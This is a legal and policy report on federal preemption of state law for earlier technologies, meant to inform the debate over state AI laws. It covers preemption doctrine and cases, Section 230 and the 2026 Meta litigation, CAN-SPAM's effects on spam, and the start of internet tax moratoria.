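# Lessons from federal preemption fights over earlier emerging technologies

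## How federal law displaces state law, and how to judge the result

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law in the United States. It matters for new technologies because state legislatures often regulate them first. Congress or a federal agency then has to decide whether to keep the state rules, add a national minimum beneath them, or replace them with a single national rule. Americans have had this argument over the early internet, online gambling, autonomous vehicles, cryptocurrency and event contracts (tradable contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens). They are now having it over state safety laws for artificial intelligence (AI), so the older disputes are worth revisiting.

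The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's constitution or statutes conflict with it. The clause does not define what counts as a conflict, and most preemption law concerns that question.

### The three kinds of preemption

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, starts by distinguishing preemption that Congress writes into a statute from preemption that courts infer. Under express preemption, a clause in a federal statute bars some class of state law. Courts find field preemption when they infer, from extensive federal regulation or a dominant federal interest, that Congress left the states no room to regulate. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive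 equipment.

Conflict preemption is also inferred, and it comes in two forms. In one, it is impossible for a company to obey both federal and state law. In the other, the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court uses "impossible" loosely, so a company may meet that test even if it could have asked a federal agency for permission to follow the state's rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

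The three kinds of preemption overlap. A court can find implied preemption even when a statute has an express clause, so the statute can displace more state law than the clause covers. Congress can preempt state law only through rules for private parties, because the separate anticommandeering rule forbids it to order states to pass, keep or refrain from passing laws. That rule decided the sports-betting case *Murphy v. NCAA*.

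### One accident report under several federal designs

Suppose a state gives operators of a new machine 3 days to report a serious accident, and Congress then passes a statute giving them 15. An operator can obey both laws by reporting within 3 days, so impossibility preemption doesn't apply. If the statute doesn't mention state law, the 3-day deadline probably stays in force. Its opponents would have to argue obstacle preemption. They would say that Congress chose 15 days so that operators could investigate first, and that a 3-day deadline forces them to report guesses. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that Congress had this purpose.

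Congress usually addresses preemption in the statute. States may set stricter rules if the 15 days are a floor, but not if they are a ceiling. A savings clause can then preserve the state laws or lawsuits it lists. Three state responses fare differently under each design.

| Federal design | State's 3-day deadline | State copy of the 15-day deadline | Injured person's suit claiming the operator should have given warning sooner |
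|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ceiling on "additional or different" requirements | Falls | Survives | Usually falls |
| Field preemption | Falls | Falls | Depends how widely a court draws the field |
| Ceiling with a savings clause for lawsuits | Falls | Survives | Survives, unless it obstructs a federal purpose |

The ceiling preempts the 3-day deadline even though operators could easily meet it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court held that a clause of this type preempted California's slaughterhouse rules, although slaughterhouses could follow both the state and federal rules. A state may still copy the federal deadline, because a copy is neither additional nor different. Adkins and colleagues explain that the state may generally attach its own remedy to the copy, such as damages. A ceiling can therefore leave states some role in enforcement,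 a role that field preemption removes.

Whether the lawsuit can proceed may depend on one word in the federal clause. When a clause bars state "requirements", courts normally read that word to include the duties that judges impose through tort suits, which are civil claims for injury. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a clause barring "a law or regulation" about boat safety covered only statutes and regulations, so the injury suit went ahead.

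Savings clauses are less dependable than they look. The statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) provided that compliance with federal car-safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt a suit against the manufacturer, but then held that the statute preempted the suit by implication. An operator in the invented case could try the same argument, that Congress wanted 15 days of investigation and a verdict against the operator for reporting on day ten would defeat that purpose.

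In May 2026, a savings clause protected a lawsuit from federal preemption in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck struck his vehicle. According to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers*, he sued the broker that had hired the trucking company, alleging that the broker knew of the company's poor federal safety rating. Federal law bars state rules related to trucking companies' prices, routes and services, but preserves state authority over motor-vehicle safety. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers* points out that the Court did not decide whether the main clause covered the claim, because the safety exception was enough.

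Congress can also soften an override with a waiver or a sunset. With a waiver, the state would apply to a federal agency for permission to keep its 3-day deadline. With a sunset, the ceiling would lapse on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. A moratorium, which bans state legislation or enforcement for a fixed period, also has an end date, but Congress can pass one without setting any federal rule. In that case, the 3-day deadline would not apply, no 15-day deadline would replace it, and operators would not have to report to anyone until the moratorium ended.

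### How high is a ceiling?

A single statute can set both a floor and a ceiling for state regulation. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that states may generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) but may not impose labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court considered the labelling restriction in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

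John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the claim by seven votes to two.

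The justices disagreed over how to describe the federal duty. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, said the duty was to use the approved label, so a cancer warning was plainly an addition. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, said it was the statute's general requirement that warnings be adequate, which Missouri law merely repeated. As a good example, she cited the EPA's fine against Monsanto for a label that lacked a warning about leaks, even though the agency had approved that label. The majority answered that such a general description would leave none of the uniformity Congress had asked for. On the majority's reading, the more specific an agency's approvals, the less a state can add. The Court also noted that a state may still ban the pesticide outright, so Missouri may prohibit Roundup even though it may not require a cancer warning on it.

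### The presumption against preemption

Many preemption clauses have two plausible readings, and since 1947 the Court has had a presumption against preemption to help choose between them. Judges assume that Congress left the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare alone unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), an earlier pesticide case, the Court described a duty to prefer the reading that disfavours preemption even when the other reading is just as plausible.

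The Supreme Court never applied the presumption against preemption consistently. Adkins and colleagues list seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court found preemption without invoking the presumption. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin Cal. Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court considered whether Puerto Rico could restructure the debts of its public utilities. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that because the federal bankruptcy statute had an express preemption clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption", and that the statute's plain wording was the best evidence of what Congress intended.

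Lower courts disagreed about how broadly to read *Franklin*. Federal appeals courts in the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits stopped applying the presumption to express preemption clauses. The Third Circuit kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated, reasoning that *Franklin* had not involved such a subject. In March 2026 the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group supporting Monsanto, told the justices that courts were still confused. *Durnell* did little to resolve this. Kavanaugh's opinion rests on the text and never mentions the presumption. That is consistent with *Franklin*, but the Court has left out the presumption before and returned to it a year later.

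The justices' politics are a poor predictor of how they vote on preemption. In April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor*, Thomas wrote for a majority of six that included all three liberal justices, while Chief Justice John Roberts, Kavanaugh and Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026) suggested, based on that vote, that Monsanto might struggle to get five votes. Monsanto got seven, including that of Thomas, who also wrote a separate opinion doubting that the action of a federal agency, as opposed to a statute, can count as supreme law. No other justice joined that opinion, but its reasoning is relevant to any attempt to preempt state law by regulation.

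Drafters of a federal technology law would be safer assuming that courts will no longer reliably read a vague express preemption clause in the states' favour.

### Which level of government should set the rule?

Whether Congress should preempt state law is a separate question. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) uses a rule of thumb from economics: each subject should be left to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policy.

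The argument for central rules is strongest where economies of scale are large, as in commercial aviation or drug development, because each variation between states adds compliance work for the same product. In telecommunications and payments, fragmentation also makes the service less valuable to every user. A state legislature cannot easily measure the burdens its rule places on people in other states, and it does not answer to them. Federal agencies can also draw on more expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility, and most states could not build an agency with comparable skills.

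States do better where markets differ from place to place and consumers gain more from locally fitted rules than firms lose from the variety. Different states can also test different rules. They can act while Congress is deadlocked, sometimes to end the deadlock. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s over the industry's opposition. Once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits, carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised one in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, with a waiver available only to California. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could tolerate two standards but not more.

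Domenic Powell's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, published in The Regulatory Review, argues that states coordinate more than critics of a state "patchwork" acknowledge. Bank supervisors run joint examinations, attorneys general file joint suits, and the Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes. As Powell accepts, this coordination reduces the burden of differing rules but doesn't remove it.

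Powell's warning about preemption comes from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, blocked states from enforcing their consumer-protection laws against those banks. Illinois's former attorney general later told the official inquiry that the office had been zealous in thwarting the states and lax in protecting consumers. She had been on the losing side of that dispute, and we can't tell from her testimony how much the federal rule contributed to the crash compared with other causes. Still, she described a risk that the economic argument for central rules tends to leave out, which is that a federal agency will displace state enforcers and then do little itself. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by providing that a state law is not inconsistent with the federal one merely because it gives consumers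 greater protection.

Preemption also carries risk for industry, because a single national regulator can become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation.

### Comparing one fight with another

The effects of preemption can be measured only if it happened, so this report separates enacted, attempted and claimed preemption. Enacted preemption is in force through a statute or a binding agency rule. Attempted preemption never became law. One example is the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026) stresses in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium would have barred state rules whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. Preemption is claimed when a company or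 an agency argues that existing federal law already displaces a state's rule and no court has settled the point. A claim can change category, as Monsanto's did when the Supreme Court accepted it in June 2026, after nearly every court that had considered it had rejected it.

Where preemption did take effect, four questions allow a comparison across technologies.

1. How long did a binding federal safety standard take? "Safety standard" here covers any binding requirement meant to prevent harm to users or the public, financial harm included. Voluntary guidance does not count, and neither does a statute that only permits an agency to write rules later.

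2. Was the federal standard stricter or weaker than the state rules it displaced? In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food with a much weaker national one. A rule weaker than the strictest state's may still exceed what most states had, and weaker need not mean worse: experts broadly agreed that the food Vermont wanted labelled posed no additional risk.

3. What could states still enforce? When Congress overrode state nutrition labels, it let state officials enforce the federal rules but not change them. National banks before 2008 faced no such second enforcer.

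4. What happened to the harm? This matters most and is the hardest to answer, because a national rule removes the untreated states that would have served as a comparison. A fall in injuries or losses after preemption may have come from better technology or a shrinking market, and a rise may reflect nothing more than wider use.

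## Immunity from state liability: online platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and other online services from most state-law liability for what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, before most of the platforms it now protects existed. Section 230 put almost nothing in place of the state tort law it displaced, whereas the pesticide statute in *Durnell* displaced state warnings in favour of labels that a federal agency had approved.

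### The Prodigy ruling

Under the common law of defamation, a newspaper that prints a libel is liable as its publisher, but a bookseller is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In the 1990s, courts had to fit online services into these categories. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York decided that CompuServe was not liable because it was a distributor that did not review the forum where the libel appeared and did not know about the libel.

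The brokerage Stratton Oakmont then sued the online service Prodigy over anonymous posts accusing the brokerage of fraud. Prodigy, unlike CompuServe, screened its message boards for offensive language. The state court in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) called this screening "editorial control" and treated Prodigy as a publisher, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks (2024) told a House committee. A service that screened some posts therefore risked liability for every post it missed, while one that screened nothing was fairly safe. Representative Chris Cox called the ruling "backward" and co-sponsored Section 230 to reverse it.

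### What the statute provides

Section 230, formally titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, protects online services in two ways. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

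Subsection (e)(3) applies these protections to state law. Its first sentence lets states enforce any law consistent with Section 230, and its second bars suits and liability under any inconsistent state or local law. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen called the second sentence "simply a preemption provision" and traced its history. The original House text had only the first sentence. Congress added the second while reconciling the House and Senate bills, and the conference report described the changes as "minor modifications".

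If a user posts a false review accusing a restaurant of poisoning its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but not the website, because a libel claim would treat the website as the review's publisher. The website can also delete the review without owing the user anything. It loses its protection if it was "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the accusation, for example by writing it.

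The exceptions to Section 230 include federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law. State criminal law is not among them, which became important in the fight over sex-trafficking advertisements.

### How *Zeran* widened the protection

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous America Online (AOL) user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. AOL took down the first advertisement, but new ones appeared. Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly after it learned of the advertisements.

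Zeran's lawyers argued, plausibly, that Section 230 leaves a distributor's liability intact because it mentions publishers and speakers, and that AOL became a distributor with knowledge when Zeran complained. In the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected this argument, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher. He also reasoned that a service carrying millions of messages could not investigate every complaint, so it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Faced with liability for each message, he wrote, services "might choose to severely restrict the number and type of messages posted".

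An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, objected that Wilkinson had found a broad free-speech purpose in a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. The objection has some force, because after *Zeran* a service that ignores every complaint has the same protection under (c)(1) as one that investigates them all. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar criticism in 2020. But other courts largely followed *Zeran*. *Section 230*, Holmes's overview for Congress, describes courts using the section to bar many kinds of lawsuits and to preempt state laws that would make services liable for third-party content.

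Congress imposed few duties on platforms in return for immunity. A 1998 amendment requires services to tell new customers that parental-control products are commercially available. Federal law also requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material they come across, although they need not look for it. Platforms had no general federal duty to remove harmful content until the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives them 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Section 230 does not affect copyright claims, and copyright owners have had a notice-based removal process since 1998, much like the one Zeran had wanted for libel.

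### Backpage and the sex-trafficking laws

The classified ad site Backpage became the main American venue for sex ads after Craigslist closed its adult-services section in 2010. Some of the people advertised were children. In 2012 Washington State made it a crime to knowingly publish an ad for commercial sex that depicted a minor. A publisher could not use ignorance of the person's age as a defense unless it had tried to check an identity document.

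Backpage sued before the law could take effect, and a federal judge blocked it. He found that Section 230 probably preempted the law, because a website could comply only by vetting what its users wrote, and that the law probably also violated the First Amendment. Federal judges blocked similar laws in Tennessee and New Jersey in 2013. That year, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress to exempt state criminal law from Section 230, as federal criminal law already was. Even with that exemption, the states would still have had to overcome the First Amendment.

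Victims did little better with civil suits. In *Doe v. Backpage* (2016), three women who said traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors sued under the federal trafficking statute and a Massachusetts equivalent. They objected to the site's design because it did not verify advertisers' phone numbers, accepted anonymous payment, and stripped identifying data from photographs. The First Circuit held that these were choices about how to publish other people's advertisements, so Section 230 barred both the federal and state claims. The Washington Supreme Court had let a comparable suit continue in 2015 because the plaintiffs alleged that Backpage had helped develop the advertisements.

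A Senate investigation later found substantial evidence for that allegation. It reported in January 2017 that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a person was under age and then published the rest of the advertisement. A company that edits an advertisement to conceal a crime has a weak claim to be a mere host. But the investigators had used subpoenas to get the company's internal records, and a plaintiff whose case ends on a motion to dismiss can't obtain the records that might show the company doesn't deserve immunity.

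Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, which took effect on 11 April 2018. The act made it a federal crime to operate an online service with intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. It also added subsection (e)(5) to Section 230, which excludes some federal civil claims and state prosecutions from the section's immunity.

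FOSTA's exception gave the states less than they had asked for. A state may prosecute only if the conduct would also violate one of two federal criminal statutes, so it cannot enforce a stricter rule of its own. The exception covers civil claims under the federal trafficking statute but not state tort claims. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the civil exception further in *Does v. Reddit* (2022), requiring victims to show that the website's own conduct broke the federal trafficking law. FOSTA also does not require sites to check ages, a requirement Washington had tried to impose.

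Federal prosecutors closed Backpage without FOSTA. They seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before the law took effect, and brought charges under older statutes on prostitution and money laundering. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the offence FOSTA created only once, against the operator of a site called CityXGuide. Justice Department officials said they had rarely used it because the law was new and racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. No court had awarded a victim damages under the new provision. The auditors also reported that the market had scattered across sites, many of them based abroad, and that investigators found it harder to get evidence from these sites.

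Lawful services withdrew too. Craigslist closed its entire personals section in March 2018, after Congress passed FOSTA. In *Erased* (2020), a survey of about 100 sex workers by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling, nearly three-quarters said their finances had become less stable after the change, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Online advertising had let them screen clients before meeting them. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of Backpage's closure, which happened the same week the law took effect. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp had earlier estimated that the arrival of Craigslist's erotic-services section reduced the female homicide rate by 10 to 17%. That estimate seems too large, since sex workers are a small share of all women killed, but it also suggests that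 online advertising made sex work safer.

FOSTA probably did some harm to the people it was meant to protect, and there is little evidence that it increased prosecutions enough to offset that harm. This is a reason to doubt FOSTA's exception to Section 230, but we can't infer from it how a law with a defined duty, such as checking identity documents, would have performed.

### Did immunity help the internet more than it hurt users?

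Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* opens by saying that no statute has had a bigger impact on the internet. A site that publishes reviews, videos or second-hand listings from millions of strangers can't check them all, and a start-up can't afford to defend many lawsuits. Without Section 230's protection, such firms would have to vet every post, delete anything contentious or close.

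The size of the effect is harder to establish. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that lenient American liability and privacy rules help explain why American internet companies overtook those of Europe and Asia. American firms also had more venture capital and a large single-language market, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Section 230. A 2017 study by the consultancy NERA, commissioned by an internet trade group, estimated that weakening the legal protections for online intermediaries would eliminate 425,000 jobs and reduce output by $44 billion a year. Those estimates cover copyright as well as Section 230, and they depend on assumptions about how firms would react. Craigslist's reaction to FOSTA is better evidence that the threat of liability makes companies withdraw lawful services, though it comes from an unusually hazardous line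 of business.

Critics of this immunity argue that a company spends too little on preventing harm that falls on other people. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. He argued that the app was defective because it lacked ordinary safeguards against impersonation. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of his claims, which left Grindr with little financial reason to build those safeguards.

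Social-media companies may also have a reason to build harmful features. According to the complaint in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, charges advertisers each time an advertisement appears on screen, so it earns more when teenagers stay longer. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

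Section 230 did not necessarily cause this. Instagram offers much the same product in Europe, where a host can lose its protection once it knows that a post is illegal. Liability for individual posts may have little effect on a product whose main danger, if the plaintiffs are right, is how long people use it. Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers came to the same view and stopped suing over posts.

### From content to design

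*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents alleged that Snap knew many users wrongly believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed, reasoning that Snap had a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product and could have met it by removing the filter, without reading or deleting users' messages.

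*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech rather than information provided by someone else. This reasoning goes much further than *Lemmon*'s, because almost every large platform now chooses what to show its users.

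Not all other courts agreed. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, holding that sorting and recommending posts is part of publishing them. That month, the Ninth Circuit also barred design claims against Grindr by a user whom adult men had raped when he was 15, because the duty he proposed would have required the app to prevent certain users from communicating with each other.

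The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts took a narrow view of Section 230's protection in April 2026. The state had sued Meta over Instagram's frequent notifications, its endless and automatically playing feed, its disappearing posts, and the unpredictable timing of its "likes". The court held that these claims concerned harm from Meta's own design, regardless of what users posted. It also allowed claims that Meta had misled the public about safety, because Meta had made those statements itself. According to News From The States, this was the first time a state's highest court had held that Section 230 does not protect against complaints about specific features. The ruling came before trial, so the court took the state's allegations as true.

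The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, wrote that the decision "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in Massachusetts. Such critics worry that design and content are hard to separate. An endless feed of dull videos would addict nobody, so a claim about the feed may really be a claim about its content. That argument is good for the feed but poor for notifications that wake a child at 2 a.m., because Meta can switch those off without considering what they contain. A workable test is whether the company could meet the proposed duty without monitoring users' posts, and the Ninth Circuit has mostly decided its cases on that basis.

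### The trials of 2026

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026, the first in New Mexico, where the state had sued. On 6 August the judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treating young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The second jury, in Los Angeles, heard the case of Kaley, who was 20 and said her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. It found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the evidence involved content that Section 230 protects, while Kaley's lawyers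 kept to features such as autoplay. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta "a terrible company" but warned readers against celebrating.

Meta was also trying to stop thousands of similar suits in federal court. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that Section 230 barred some of the design claims but not others. Meta wanted to appeal at once, arguing that the section gives it immunity from being sued at all. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit held that the section provides only a defence to liability, which Meta could raise on appeal after a final judgment. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* was right that the decision did not change the scope of the defence. The practical effect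 is still considerable, because a platform that loses its motion to dismiss must now normally hand over its internal documents, the kind of evidence that brought down Backpage, and go to trial before it can appeal.

A federal trial of claims by state attorneys general began in Oakland eight days later, and Meta settled in the trial's second week. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out terms agreed with 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. Users under 18 would be limited to two hours a day by default and would have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either limit. Meta would also hide like counts from them, strengthen its age checks and accept an independent auditor who can report concerns to the states.

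Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, so the design changes may matter more to the company than the money. Some of these changes also depend on Meta's competitors. The daily limit for teenagers would fall to one hour if rivals accept similar terms, presumably because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to another app.

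A federal statute could have bound every platform from the start, but Congress hadn't passed one. The states obtained these terms less than three years after suing, mostly by enforcing ordinary consumer-protection law. It is too early to know whether the changes will improve teenagers' health, and the Associated Press noted that child-safety experts had dismissed Meta's earlier safety features as window dressing. Meta had introduced those features itself, without an outside auditor.

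The settlement did not resolve the private lawsuits. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reported the start of a second Los Angeles case in October. Snap settled with the two plaintiffs in November during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Kaley's case therefore remains the most likely to show companies whether a jury's verdict on platform design can survive Section 230.

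## National ceilings and moratoria: spam, internet taxes, privacy and broadband

Section 230 removed most state liability for users' posts and put few federal duties in its place. Congress handled other early internet disputes differently. It replaced state spam laws with a weaker national rule and banned certain state taxes. It left states some room to regulate children's privacy and never overrode their data breach laws. On broadband, a federal agency rather than Congress tried to override the states, and a court stopped it.

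### Spam: California's opt-in rule and the federal opt-out

By late 2003, 38 states had passed laws on unsolicited commercial email. California's newest, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, was among the strictest. FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* explains that advertisers would have needed a recipient's express consent or an existing business relationship before sending commercial email. Delaware was the only other state with an opt-in rule, and only its attorney general could enforce it. California would also have let recipients sue for $1,000 per message.

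President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on the day California's opt-in rule was supposed to start. Under the Act, an advertiser may email anyone until that person opts out. Each message must disclose that it is an advertisement and include an accurate header, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* identified preemption as the reason the Act had so much industry support.

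CAN-SPAM sets a ceiling by displacing state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception" in a message. General state laws on trespass, contract and fraud still apply. State attorneys general and internet service providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't. A Californian who received an honest but unwanted mortgage advertisement would have had a $1,000 claim under the state law, but could only unsubscribe under the federal one.

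### Did CAN-SPAM reduce spam?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, thought the Act was working. For its 2005 report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act*, staff joined the mailing lists of 100 leading online retailers and then tried to unsubscribe. Every retailer that emailed them offered an opt-out, and 89% honoured all the requests. America Online said its members had received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. But the FTC attributed much of the reduction in spam reaching inboxes to better filters, and said the opt-out rule codified what reputable retailers already did.

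Studies of spam itself were much less encouraging. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed about 2.07 million messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to bait addresses set up only to attract spammers. He tested whether monthly trends changed when the Act took effect and found no change in volume. Compliance with two of the three requirements he tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell. He also found no sign that spammers had moved their sending computers out of the United States. His software judged compliance crudely, for instance by searching for the word "unsubscribe", but an earlier check he cites also found low and falling compliance, from 14.3% of a sample of spam six months after the Act began to 5.7% two years later.

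The filtering company MX Logic also changed its assessment. The FTC had cited its data in 2005 as evidence that spam was declining. As the CAN-SPAM Act's third anniversary approached, the company's technology chief called the law "a fairly big disappointment", according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. The share of spam that complied with the Act had never exceeded 7%, and in 2006 it never reached 1%.

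These findings are compatible because the FTC studied well-known retailers and Kigerl studied unsolicited mail. Lawful advertisers had a rule they could follow under the Act, while criminals ignored it. A later study, Kigerl (2015), *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, used 5.5 million messages over 15 years and concluded that jail terms deterred spammers but fines did not.

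California's law probably wouldn't have stopped the criminals either, since they were already breaking the looser CAN-SPAM Act, but it would have bound the retailers who obeyed that Act. Preemption therefore harmed consumers mainly by allowing more advertising they hadn't agreed to receive and taking away their right to sue over it. People disagreed about how useful that right was. California's attorney general's office told the FTC that state penalties were easier to win than federal damages, because one email does a recipient so little measurable harm. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin doubted that individuals could track spammers down at all. State officials made little use of the federal powers they kept. In the Act's first two years, three attorneys general filed three federal suits.

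### How much did the exception for deception save?

Two federal appeals courts refused to treat every technical inaccuracy as "falsity or deception", which would have let states use the exception to regulate email in detail. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that CAN-SPAM preempted claims under Oklahoma law over immaterial errors in email headers. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), James Gordon, who collected spam and sued the senders, argued that a marketing company had broken Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act by sending email from domain names that did not identify it. The Ninth Circuit held that fanciful domain names were not deceptive, partly because anyone could look up who had registered them, so CAN-SPAM preempted the claims.

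Shoppers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy under Washington's spam law over subject lines announcing that a 50%-off sale was about to end when it wasn't. Old Navy argued that the law covered only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), Justice Steven González wrote for the Washington Supreme Court that the law covers any false or misleading information in a subject line. The penalty was $500 for each email that violated the law, and recipients did not have to prove any loss.

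Before June 2025, retailers had faced eight suits under the Washington law. By the following spring they had faced more than 100, according to a legislative report quoted by the law firm Seyfarth. Retailers argued that CAN-SPAM preempted the claims. Judge James Robart of the Western District of Washington rejected that argument in *Harrison Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* explains that he distinguished *Gordon* because it concerned the sender's identity, whereas this case concerned the subject line. Other trial judges in the state agreed, although Ballard Spahr (2026) reported in April that defendants in at least two cases had asked for an early appeal.

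The distinction is reasonable because a false deadline is much closer to ordinary deceit than an odd domain name is. But the two appeals courts had stressed material deception, and Washington did not require anyone to have believed the subject line or acted on it, so an appeals court could still side with the retailers.

Washington's legislature acted before any appeals court did, within about a year of the start of the litigation its own law had caused. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) limits liability to senders who knew the subject line was misleading, or whose circumstances imply that they knew. It also cuts the penalty to $100, and BakerHostetler's *Some Relief for the Re Line* notes that it covers any suit filed after 11 June 2026, even over older emails. The federal ceiling had not prevented this wave of suits against retailers, which began more than 21 years after CAN-SPAM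 took effect.

### A three-year tax moratorium that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. It also barred "multiple" taxes on online commerce, where two states tax the same sale without crediting each other's tax, and "discriminatory" taxes, which fall on online sales but not equivalent offline sales.

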